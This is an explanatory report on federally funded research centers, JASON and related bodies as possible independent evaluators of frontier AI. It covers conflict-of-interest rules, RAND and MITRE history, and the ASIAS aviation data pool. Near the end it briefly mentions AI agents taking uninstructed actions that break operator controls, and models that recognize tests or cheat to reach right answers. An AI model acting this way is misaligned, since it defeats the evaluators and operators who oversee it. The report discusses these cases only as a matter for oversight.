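# Federally funded research centers and JASON as models for independent technical advice on AI

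## What federally funded research centers and JASON are

Government agencies often have to judge technologies that they do not build. An air force choosing a radar needs to know whether it will work, but the people best able to judge usually work for the companies that want to sell it one. An agency can try to hire such people itself, though federal pay and hiring rules make that hard. Since the 1940s, US agencies have also paid outside organizations to run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which work for the government for decades and may not compete with the companies they assess. The RAND Corporation, the MITRE Corporation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run some of the best known. JASON, a group of about 70 academic scientists who study technical questions for agencies part-time, does a related job on a far smaller scale.

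Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These companies know the most about what the systems can do and where they fail, but they also sell them. Some have therefore suggested that an FFRDC, or something like JASON, could hold part of that knowledge for the government. The term FFRDC covers nuclear weapons laboratories and solar telescopes as well as the think tanks that people usually have in mind.

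### The legal definition

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal purchasing, defines FFRDCs. Under *Part 35*, an FFRDC meets a special, long-term research or development need that neither the agency's own staff nor its existing contractors can meet "as effectively". The agency has to show only that others would do the work less well, not that nobody else could do it, and much of the dispute between FFRDCs and private firms is about how much discretion this leaves the agency. The test is stricter when a center works for an agency other than its own, because the work must then be unavailable from the private sector.

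An FFRDC has a sponsor and an operator. The sponsor is the federal agency that funds the center, oversees it and answers for its overall use. The operator runs the center and may be a university or group of universities, another nonprofit, or an industrial firm, so long as the center is either autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent. Many operators are nonprofits, but Leidos Biomedical Research, which runs the government's cancer research laboratory at Frederick, Maryland, is part of a large for-profit contractor. RAND and MITRE are operators, though people often loosely call them FFRDCs. RAND, for example, is a private nonprofit that operates four FFRDCs and also does other work.

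The sponsor and the center sign an agreement of at most five years. The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew it, for up to five years at a time, after a review of whether the need still exists, whether someone else could now meet it, how cost-effectively the operator manages the center, and whether the center has kept its objectivity and its knowledge of its field. In practice the relationships last much longer than five years. For example, Marcy Gallo of the Congressional Research Service reports in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) that RAND has run the Air Force's center since 1946 and that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The regulation's drafters encouraged long relationships on the ground that continuity attracts good staff and lets a center learn its sponsor's needs.

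A center can also continue under a new operator. In 2018, after health and safety problems under the previous contractor, the Energy Department gave the contract for Los Alamos National Laboratory to a new partnership. The University of California was part of both the old and new management teams.

Besides steady funding, the center gets access to government data and suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage), disclose its affairs to the sponsor, and not compete with private firms.

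### Three types, and where the money goes

The Defense Department devised a classification that divides FFRDCs into three types. The National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list of FFRDCs, later adopted it.

A research and development laboratory develops and prototypes new technology and passes it on to industry. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department, is one. A study and analysis center produces analysis and advice for policymakers and strategists, as all four of RAND's centers do. A systems engineering and integration center helps an agency work out what a complex system must do, choose among designs, and test whether the result performs. MITRE's largest center, the National Security Engineering Center, does this for the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021),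 an earlier edition of Gallo's report, adds that these centers often help their sponsors evaluate programs that for-profit firms carry out. Of the three types, this type is the closest to what people want from an independent judge of AI systems.

Some of the labels are imprecise. MITRE runs six centers, which span all three types on the master list. Its aviation center is listed as a laboratory and its Medicare and Medicaid center as a study and analysis center.

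As of February 2026, by Gallo's count, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 FFRDCs: 26 laboratories, 10 study and analysis centers and 5 systems engineering centers. The Energy Department had 16 and the Defense Department 10. Together they carried out more than $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, which was 17% of all such spending, up from 5% in fiscal 1953. (The 2021 edition has 42 centers and $15.4 billion for fiscal 2020. That smaller sum is what agencies reported committing to the centers, a different measure from the centers' own spending, so the two figures do not show a doubling.)

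The centers of RAND, MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory compare as follows, with Gallo's figures for federally funded research and development spending in fiscal 2024.

| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Type | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Air Force | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| Arroyo Center | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 37.7 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
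| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | Systems engineering | 1,431.7 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | MITRE | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security | Systems engineering | 281.2 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | MITRE | Homeland Security | Systems engineering | 250.3 |
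| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | MITRE | Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | 248.8 |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | MITRE | Transportation | Laboratory | 163.8 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Systems engineering | 23.6 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Defense | Laboratory | 1,360.6 |

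RAND's four centers total about $235 million, and MITRE's six total about $2.4 billion. The gap reflects the kind of work they do. Writing a study takes analysts and time, while engineering support for a weapons program can take hundreds of people for years, and a laboratory has buildings and machines to maintain.

Gallo's figures, added up by type, show that the ten study and analysis centers spent about $885 million, under 3% of all FFRDC spending, while the laboratories spent about $27 billion. The Energy Department's laboratories alone account for more than two-thirds of the total. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the government pays for independent advice, because it mostly reflects the cost of running Sandia, Los Alamos and the other laboratories. An AI body modeled on a RAND center and one modeled on Lincoln would both be FFRDCs, but their budgets could differ by a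 factor of twenty or more.

### How the legal form took shape

The government set up contractor-run laboratories before it had rules for them. During the Second World War it established Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to work on the atomic bomb. Lincoln Laboratory dates its founding to 1951, when MIT set it up at the Air Force's request to design a defense against Soviet bombers. Gallo groups it with the wartime laboratories as a radar project, apparently confusing it with MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar during the war and closed soon after. MITRE split off from Lincoln in 1958 to do the systems engineering for the resulting air-defense network. Lincoln and MITRE are therefore products of the Cold War, when the Air Force had to buy a computer system of a kind nobody had built before, a problem closer to the one the government now faces with AI.

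Until 1967 officials called these bodies Federal Contract Research Centers. In November of that year the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated research across agencies, gave them their present name and sent the agencies a list of criteria. A center had to:

- carry out or manage research and development, under federal direction;
- be a separate organization, or a separate unit within its parent;
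- get at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency;
- have a relationship with its sponsor of about five years or more;
- work mostly in facilities that the government owned or paid for;
- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

The tests on this list concern budget and organization, not secrets, conflicts of interest, or whether the center can tell its sponsor something unwelcome.

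In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office for purchasing rules, revised the policy in a letter to agencies, and in 1990 it wrote the letter's principles into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Today's section 35.017 describes the special need, the privileged access and the duties that go with it, and no longer includes the 70% threshold or the minimum budget. People who speak of "the FFRDC model" for AI almost always mean the relationship described in the 1990 text, not the 1967 funding formula.

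Congress has also placed limits on the Defense Department (which has also used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order). According to Gallo, every defense appropriations bill since 1993 has prohibited the department from establishing new FFRDCs. Congress limits how much technical staff time the department may buy from its existing centers each year. This limit, called the staff-year ceiling, does not cover work the centers do for other agencies. In 2018, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that demand was well above the ceiling and that they were postponing work to later years.

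The regulation is now under revision. After an April 2025 executive order on simplifying federal procurement, the council that maintains the regulation began posting replacement text part by part, for agencies to adopt before any formal rulemaking. The new part on research appeared on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's note *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction*. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the drafters changed little in the rules on FFRDCs. They moved the rules to a new subpart, 35.4, and put them into plainer English, but kept the special-need test, the five-year term and the review before renewal.

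One sentence did become stricter. The old text said it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, while the new text says centers "must not" do so. The practical effect is probably small, because the old rules already required sponsors to prohibit their centers from competing with private firms for federal contracts.

Both versions are currently in circulation. *Part 35* (2026), the official codified text as of March 13, 2026, keeps the old structure. But according to Wiley's client alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the council's replacement texts. The council published a proposed rule covering Part 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final version. Some of the changes that ExecutiveGov highlights in *FAR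 Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* concern ordinary research contracts, including one that drops a preference for well-established sources.

### JASON

JASON is a group of scientific advisers, most of them university professors and many of them physicists. It is not an FFRDC, so section 35.017 does not govern it. Existing members choose new ones, whereas a sponsor or operator chooses a center's staff. The members hold security clearances and have studied technical questions for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and others since 1960, mainly during a few weeks each summer. JASON has no laboratory and almost no permanent staff, and for much of its history MITRE has handled its contracts. It typically writes a report on one question from an agency, such as whether a proposed sensor could work. Like an FFRDC, it has access to secret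 material and has nothing to sell, and both matter for advice on AI. It is smaller than an FFRDC, and its members earn their living elsewhere.

### Neighbors that people confuse with FFRDCs

The closest counterpart to an FFRDC is the university affiliated research center, or UARC, a Defense Department research body inside a university with the same long-term tie to a sponsor and similar access to sensitive information. The best known of the 15 is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Gallo puts federal funding for individual UARCs in fiscal 2023 at between $355,000 and $963 million. A UARC must include education in its mission, and it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for public and private contracts. Oversight is also looser. The military service or agency that sponsors a UARC supervises it, whereas the primary sponsor of a Defense Department FFRDC must approve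 all work before it goes on contract. The department created UARCs by policy, and no statute defines them. A UARC might therefore be quicker to set up for AI than an FFRDC, but somewhat less insulated from the market.

In an in-house laboratory, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, the researchers are federal employees. They have no more reason to favor a vendor than FFRDC staff do. The contractor that runs an FFRDC has more flexibility, because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not bind it. That may be the most important difference for AI, where private salaries are so high. Close federal oversight can reduce this advantage. In 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, three think tanks with quite different politics, jointly complained that the Energy Department used hundreds of site-office staff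 to double-check its laboratories' decisions, and so lost much of the benefit of hiring contractors. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories are FFRDCs, but the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is an in-house laboratory run by the department's own employees.

A consultancy normally competes with other firms for government work, and it can advise an agency one year and a supplier the next. A sponsoring agency, however, can give work to its FFRDC without competition, under an exemption in the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984.

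Private firms have long objected to that exemption. In 2012 their trade association, the Professional Services Council, argued that companies could do systems engineering as well as the FFRDCs or better, and that a 2009 law on weapons buying had created a good number of firms without conflicts of interest. The council's members would get the work, so its claims about their quality deserve some skepticism. But the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon and as a body has no such stake, agreed with much of the argument in 2016. It found that for-profit firms could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. The board still saw sound reasons to use the centers in many cases, though these had more to do with trust and experience than with superior skill. The centers help avoid conflicts of interest, can handle companies' confidential competitive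 information, and have long experience that firms lack.

The Defense Business Board is an example of the last neighbor, the federal advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers panels of outsiders that agencies set up or use for advice. Each panel needs a charter, members with a balance of views, and meetings that are largely open to the public, although an agency can close sessions on classified matters. A committee meets a few times a year and seldom does its own research. Advisory committees treat conflicts of interest in nearly the opposite way from FFRDCs. An agency can seat executives from the companies under discussion as industry representatives, provided it also seats people with other views.

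## No products to sell: the rule on conflicts of interest

A federal advisory committee can include members with a stake in its advice and balance them with others who disagree, but an FFRDC must be free of organizational conflicts of interest under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Much of the case for letting an FFRDC judge AI systems rests on that duty, so it matters what counts as a conflict and who has to be free of it.

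*Federal Research*, a 2019 audit by the Government Accountability Office, defines an organization as having a conflict of interest if its other interests make it unable, or potentially unable, to give impartial advice. Nobody has to show that the advice was slanted. A consultancy that earns half its income from one AI developer has a conflict when it assesses that developer's model, even if the assessment is entirely true.

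### The three forms

Procurement lawyers sort these conflicts into three forms. The categories developed in case law on an older part of the regulation, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a note by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The fullest definitions are in a rule that the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed in January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

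Unequal access to information arises when the government gives a contractor information that other bidders lack and that would help it win a contract. Suppose an agency hires a firm to run confidential tests on models from several developers. The firm sees each developer's weak points, then bids to supply the agency with its own model. The information counts only if it comes from the government, either directly or through former officials or other contractors. Learning the same things from private clients would not create this kind of conflict.

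Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements or the scoring for a contract that it or an affiliate could win. For example, an AI company might draft the test an agency will use to choose a coding assistant and fill it with tasks its own assistant does well. The definition applies even if the company skews the competition by accident.

Impaired objectivity, the conflict that matters most for advice, arises when a contractor has a financial or other interest or incentive to give advice that is less than impartial. For example, a consultancy might assess for a regulator whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon while also helping the model's developer prepare for the regulator's review. The proposed rule includes a very similar example and adds that a conflict is more likely if the same employees do both jobs. It also gives the example of a contractor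 helping an agency write rules that will later govern that contractor, which would cover an AI developer under contract to help draft AI safety standards.

These definitions are not yet in force. Congress ordered them in December 2022 and set a deadline of June 2024. In December 2025 the Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting officers that the overhauled regulation did not include them and that later policy would deal with the subject. In July 2026 two Democratic and two Republican senators asked the White House procurement office for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

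A conflict of interest does not always disqualify an ordinary contractor. Under the proposal, a contracting officer could disqualify the bidder, bar it from certain later contracts, accept a plan to reduce the risk, or decide that a risk to objectivity was small enough to tolerate. The agency's head could also waive the requirements. The rule for an FFRDC is stricter, at least on paper, because the center must be free of conflicts, not just manage them.

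### What the FFRDC rules forbid, and what they leave open

Besides the ban on using special access to compete with private firms, each center's sponsoring agreement bars it from competing for any federal contract except one to run an FFRDC. A center may still answer an agency's request for information about what it can do, unless its sponsor objects. The overhauled text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), also keeps an older rule that a center may not manufacture anything in quantity unless legislation authorizes it.

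These limits suit hardware better than software. Lincoln Laboratory can build a prototype radar and leave a company to make the radars the Air Force buys, so the line between prototype and product is fairly clear. A center that wrote a program for testing AI models could give copies to every agency at almost no cost. It is unclear whether that would count as quantity production, but a company selling a similar program would see it as competition.

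The ban on competing also need not extend beyond the center to the operator's parent organization, or to the parent's other subsidiaries, in their own work. This exemption dates back at least to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). Without it, few universities would agree to run a center, since their other researchers could no longer compete for federal contracts. But it also lets the large contractor that owns Leidos Biomedical Research, for example, bid for any federal AI work.

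The duty to be free of conflicts is broader than the ban on competing, because a parent's business can bias its center and the proposed definition expressly covers affiliates. But such a conflict may go unnoticed, because the overhauled text requires a center to disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC", which does not clearly include the parent's other clients and donors.

Each sponsoring agreement must specify whether the center may accept work from anyone other than its sponsor and, if so, from whom. The regulation lists for-profit organizations among the possibilities, so an AI developer could in principle pay a center for a study if the agreement allowed it. The only other obstacle would be the center's general duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and the sponsor would have to judge whether the payment breached it.

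The ban on competing does not cover personal conflicts of interest, such as an analyst owning shares in an AI company. As late as 2008, GAO found that few laws or department-wide policies covered personal conflicts among defense contractors' employees, even though contractor staff outnumbered government staff in many of the offices it examined. Operators now have their own policies, and some sponsors add requirements. At MITRE, for example, researchers on projects with Energy Department grants must file a financial disclosure before they join and every year afterwards, according to MITRE's *Disclosures*.

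### Where the rule came from

RAND began inside a company that sold aircraft to RAND's client. In 1946 the Army Air Forces created Project RAND under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep some of the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. According to RAND's *Our History*, the first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" in three weeks. An aircraft maker that advises an air force on future weapons could profit from its own advice.

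By RAND's account, the project separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit on May 14, 1948. The contract followed on November 1, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Philanthropy helped fund RAND's independence from the start. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, officials had agreed that RAND should be more independent, and the Ford Foundation provided $1 million in operating capital by making an interest-free loan and guaranteeing a bank loan. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research.

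MITRE was founded ten years later for a different reason. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory had built a working prototype of SAGE, the Air Force's computer network for air defense. As the prototype became an operating military system, concern grew about whether such work fitted a university's mission, according to MITRE's project history. Meanwhile, the Secretary of the Air Force had asked for a specialized group to do the system engineering, according to the IT History Society. MITRE was incorporated as a nonprofit on July 21, 1958, and hired Robert Everett as technical director along with 485 other Lincoln employees.

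None of this had much to do with a seller's bias. MIT had no computers to sell, and IBM built the machines for SAGE. Still, the result was MITRE, an engineering adviser without a factory, which now treats objectivity as central to its history. MITRE's *Our Story* says the company was founded to provide "objective advisers in systems engineering" and promises recommendations "without any conflicts of interest".

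Of the two cases, only RAND's shows an adviser leaving a seller. The lesson of MITRE's case for AI is that the institution with the best engineers may not want to look after a government system for decades. Neither founding followed a written rule, since the present wording came more than forty years after RAND left Douglas.

### Testing the argument

The case for an adviser with nothing to sell depends on three premises:

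1. A commercial stake in the outcome biases advice, or at least may do so.
2. An adviser that may not sell has no such stake.
3. The adviser does not acquire some other stake in its place.

If all three hold, an agency can trust an FFRDC's judgment of an AI model in a way that it cannot trust the developer's.

The safest premise is that an adviser's stake in the outcome may bias its advice. The procurement rules are based on that risk, not on an assumption that every interested adviser misleads its client. The 2025 proposal would forbid contracting officers to disqualify a firm on suspicion without hard facts. Bias can hurt a product as well as favor it, and the proposal also treats a contractor that evaluates a competitor's product as having a conflict of interest. An AI developer that reviewed a rival's model might fail it too readily.

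People with a stake often know the most, so an agency that excludes them loses what they know, and an unbiased adviser who doesn't understand the system is not much use. When the Air Force bought radars, it could find able engineers at universities and in its own laboratories. The loss is greater with frontier AI, where the sellers know the most.

The Professional Services Council's claim that many contractors are now free of conflicts in effect applies the second premise to private firms. If having no products makes an adviser trustworthy, a private firm with no products can be trustworthy too. According to Gallo's summary, the council accepted that before the 1990s agencies often favored FFRDCs over for-profit engineering companies to avoid potential conflicts. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1990) is an official example of that older preference. GAO reviewed the Pentagon office that oversees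 the testing of weapons in realistic conditions, and found the office's use of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, permissible and appropriate compared with using private contractors.

The council is right in principle, because a firm that gives only advice has no more to sell than MITRE does. However, such a firm has made no lasting promise to stay that way. A larger contractor can buy it, or its owners can add a product, and the contracting officer then has to review it again for conflicts of interest. An FFRDC gives up the option of selling products for as long as it remains an FFRDC. This difference probably matters more in AI than in most fields, because a developer that hands over trade secrets will want to know whom the tester might work for in three years.

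The centers also sell something in a sense, because they are paid for their studies. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, Congress told the Defense Department to review whether technical advisers to weapons programs gained unfair advantages, and the explanatory statement included FFRDCs among those advisers. The concern was tasks that agencies award to an adviser without competition. A center that recommends further study and is then paid to do it has an interest in its own recommendation. The ban on competing doesn't prevent this, because the center gets the work without competing for it.

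### Other stakes: shares, donors and second jobs

The weakest of the three premises is that the adviser gains no other stake. The largest such stake is the sponsor's money, which raises problems about the adviser's independence from the sponsor. The staff's private finances and the operator's other income can also create stakes.

GAO's 2019 audit of the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers is the best evidence on staff conflicts of interest. RAND runs three of the centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses runs one, and the fifth is the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA). The five centers had three policies on conflicts, because RAND's three share one, and all three policies included key elements of the department's instructions.

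The Institute for Defense Analyses and RAND told GAO that they screen people when they hire them and again at the start of each project. The institute's software checks whether staff or members of their households have ties to companies in the field under study. The institute may waive a holding in a single company if it is worth less than $15,000, the Pentagon's threshold for disclosure. CNA blocks people from its timecard system, and so from their pay, until they finish their ethics training.

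GAO also heard how the centers had handled particular cases. A RAND employee inherited stock in the middle of a project and sold it. Another had a spouse who did commercial work in the area under study, and RAND took that employee off the project. CNA moved someone whose spouse worked for the Navy.

These examples suggest that the screening catches ordinary problems. They do not show that the advice was unbiased, because this part of the audit covered policies and practices and did not check the studies themselves for bias. Much of the information about actual practice also came from the centers' own representatives.

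AI would put more strain on these rules. The person best able to test a frontier model may have worked for the company that built it and may hold shares in that company worth far more than $15,000. The RAND employee could sell the inherited stock, but a former employee of a private AI company may not be free to sell at will. A center would then have to keep its best-informed analyst off the subject it hired them to work on.

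The dispute over RAND's donors is about the operator's income. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND more than $15 million for work on emerging technology, including AI. The grantmaker was especially worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's October executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Politico said this requirement closely matched the funder's priorities. Critics saw a donor with a policy agenda and ties to AI companies gaining influence through a think tank that officials regarded as neutral.

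RAND's spokesman confirmed that its staff had worked on the order and described this as RAND's normal job of doing research and sharing its findings and expertise with policymakers. RAND's general policy is to screen projects for conflicts of interest, require staff to disclose their own, name the funders of its published research, and review the quality of its reports regardless of who pays for them.

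The FFRDC rules do little to settle whether Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND created a conflict of interest. The grants went to the parent organization, not to any of its four centers. Open Philanthropy was not selling anything to the government, but it did have a view about what the government should do. The proposed definition of impaired objectivity extends to "financial or other interests", which could be read to include a donor's cause.

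The evidence that Politico published shows that the funder had an opportunity to influence RAND, as critics said, but not that the money changed any finding. The reporting requirement also applied to Anthropic and the other leading developers, which makes it hard to see as a favor to them, although large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones. RAND's reply is also incomplete, because review can catch errors in a report but is less likely to reveal that a donor's interests determined which questions the researchers asked.

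Jason Matheny, RAND's president, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, so a rule covering only staff shareholdings would not have applied to his role.

### Three advisers and one unreleased model

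Suppose an agency has to judge whether an unreleased model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. The developer has agreed to confidential tests, and a bad result could delay the release for months. The agency can ask an FFRDC, a consultancy whose clients include several AI companies, or a professor who owns shares in the developer.

| | Consultancy with AI clients | FFRDC | Professor with company equity |
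|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the verdict | Fees from the developer or its rivals | No sales; possibly the parent's income or staff shares | The value of the shares |
| Kind of conflict | Impaired objectivity, and perhaps the other two forms | None by rule, if the parent and staff are clear | Personal |
| Usual remedy | Separate staff, limits on later contracts | Screening of staff, scrutiny of the parent | Sell the shares or step aside |
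| What the remedy misses | The firm still wants the client's business | Dependence on the sponsor | Loyalty to former colleagues, hopes of future work |

The consultancy's conflict is the hardest to fix. The firm can put the testers in a separate office, cut off their access to other teams' files and pay them from a separate bonus pool. The 2025 proposal calls this kind of barrier a firewall. It works well against leaks, so it would help protect the developer's secrets from the firm's other clients, but it is less effective against impaired objectivity because both the testers and the partners who own the firm know which verdict would please a client.

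The professor's conflict looks the worst but may be the easiest to fix, because selling the shares would quickly remove the financial stake. If they can't be sold, disclosure helps the agency discount the professor's opinion, though it won't know by how much. Shares in a rival would be an equal problem, since a delay to the model might raise their value.

The FFRDC starts in the best position, but the agency should still ask it three questions before handing over the model. Does the operator take money from the developer, a competitor or a donor with a position on the question? Do any of the testers hold shares? Has the center built a testing tool or defensive product that it hopes the agency will adopt after an alarming result? If the answers are satisfactory, the center should write the verdict.

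The consultancy and the professor can still contribute. One way to avoid a conflict under the 2025 proposal is to give a contractor work that needs no subjective judgment. The consultancy could run a fixed set of tests that someone else designed and record the results. The professor could disclose the shareholding, explain how the model works and where the tests might mislead, and leave before the center decides what the results mean.

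## Access to company and government secrets

The example of the unreleased model assumed that the developer would share it. Even an adviser with no commercial interests is of little use without access to the relevant information, so the FFRDC rules give a center privileged access to information in return for giving up commercial work.

### What the rules grant

The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation gives a federally funded research center more access than an ordinary contractor gets. The center can see data that belong to the government or its suppliers, even when they are sensitive or proprietary, and it can also use equipment and buildings and consult employees.

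The 2025 replacement text, as Schwabe sets it out, calls this "special access" and specifies that the employees and buildings are the government's. The only company secrets on the list are therefore "supplier data". The regulation does not define that phrase, which most naturally means information from firms that sell to the government. An AI developer with no government contract would not be a supplier, and one that sells ordinary chatbot subscriptions to an agency may have given the agency little more than product documentation.

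Even for data the government holds, the agency decides whether to grant access. Under the Energy Department's standard contract clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), the contractor "may be provided" special access.

Security clearances, nondisclosure agreements, and limits on use protect government and company secrets. A clearance lets people see classified information that they need for their work. Trade secrets are usually unclassified, so they depend on nondisclosure agreements, which a company can enforce in court. Limits on use restrict what people can do with data they are allowed to see. For example, an analyst comparing two companies' radars might need a clearance to learn how fast an enemy missile flies and a nondisclosure agreement to see each company's test results. The analyst still could not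 use one company's antenna design to help the other.

The FFRDC rules themselves protect secrets only by banning a center from using its privileged access to compete. Clearances and nondisclosure agreements come from other rules and from contracts. The ban doesn't cover an analyst who leaves the center for a company. A nondisclosure agreement can still bind that analyst, but it is hard to prove that someone used what they remember. AI developers have reason to worry about this because they recruit heavily from one another and from the small group of people who test their models.

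### How competing airlines pool their safety data

Airlines hold records that could help their rivals fly more safely, but they have good reasons to keep them private. Flight recorders capture every hard landing, and crews admit mistakes in voluntary reports to their airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize both crews and airlines. Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have pooled such records in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE runs the program through its aviation FFRDC.

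An airline joins ASIAS by signing a memorandum of understanding with MITRE's center, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The memorandum sets out how the parties may collect, store, use and release the data. The airline removes details that identify the crew and the company before sending its data, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). MITRE then combines the records with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures. Each airline still owns the data it submitted, and ASIAS promises that no other participant can see it directly.

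An executive board, rather than MITRE, approves every analysis. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations, and it sends the findings to joint government and industry teams, which decide whether anyone should act. One study looked at false or excessive terrain warnings in Northern California. These cockpit alarms warn pilots that the ground is too close, and a single airline would have seen only its own share of them. The findings later helped identify other places with frequent alarms. By ASIAS's own account, its work on terrain warnings led to three safety measures.

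Airlines can use a portal to compare their own record with an average for similar airlines, which gives them a reason to take part. The FAA started the program but has limited access to its data. In 2013 the agency had only about 70 accounts for the confidential data, and most of the inspectors who oversee airlines never saw any of it. A few saw data from the airline they oversaw because the airline chose to show them.

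The program's principles prohibit using the data to punish anyone. The NBAA (2017), a trade association for business aviation, reported that in ten years there had been no enforcement cases based on the data and no known security breaches, and no airline had left over security or privacy. The association represents operators who benefit from the program, but growth in membership supports its account. Seven airlines joined in 2007, by the program's count (a MITRE article gives four). By September 2020 there were 41, which the FAA said covered 99% of air carrier operations, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021).

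The promise not to punish has a drawback for oversight. In the 2013 audit's survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of the program thought that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to share trends with inspectors by the end of 2010, but the 2021 audit found that inspectors still did not have them.

Voluntary data also have gaps. In 2013 the program had flight-recorder data for only about 41% of airline operations. One airline captured just 60 to 75% of its recordings each month because it lacked the staff to download them all, and the FAA and MITRE could only ask for improvements. Five of the 76 safety measures that the main joint team had identified since 2007 came from the confidential data.

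In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people (National Transportation Safety Board, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). ASIAS supplied the initial estimates of how often aircraft had come close to each other near the airport, but later estimates conflicted with them, according to a presentation to the safety board (Price, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026).

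In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) listed a lack of "proactive data sharing and safety analysis" among the failings of the FAA and the Army, but it did not blame the data pool for the crash. It asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. A trusted custodian can therefore hold useful data for years without anyone acting on it in time, and for some dangers openness may work better than confidentiality.

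MITRE presents this kind of work as a specialty. In its newsletter *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), it calls itself "an objective, independent trusted third party" and cites as an example a scheme for sharing warnings about cryptocurrency crime in which members keep ownership of their data. In another article, MITRE describes a health-care fraud partnership, launched in 2012, as built on the aviation model. These are MITRE's claims about its own services, but the aviation record supports the idea that competitors will trust it with their secrets, at least on terms they helped to write.

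An AI version of the program could start with accidents and near-misses. In October 2026, three federal offices asked developers to report incidents in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An FFRDC could hold those reports.

But removing names protects an airline because dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a useful description of an incident would often reveal whose model was involved. ASIAS also looks for problems common to the whole industry, whereas an agency deciding whether one model is too dangerous to release needs an assessment of that model. To provide one, the adviser needs access to the model and perhaps to much more.

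### What an adviser would need to see at an AI company

Someone who tests a chatbot through its public website learns much less about it than the company's own researchers know. The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly in order of how much the developer gives up. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

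| What the adviser gets | What it can find out | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a released model | Whether the public product gives harmful or wrong answers | Whether a refusal means that the model lacks the ability |
| An unreleased model | The same, while the developer can still delay or change the release | Whether later changes will alter the results |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
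| Reasoning records, the working text a model writes before it answers or acts | Whether it recognized a test, or reached a right answer by cheating | Anything that affected the answer but that the model did not write down |
| Internal usage logs and monitoring records | What the model does in the company's own work, and how often things go wrong | Incidents that the monitoring missed |
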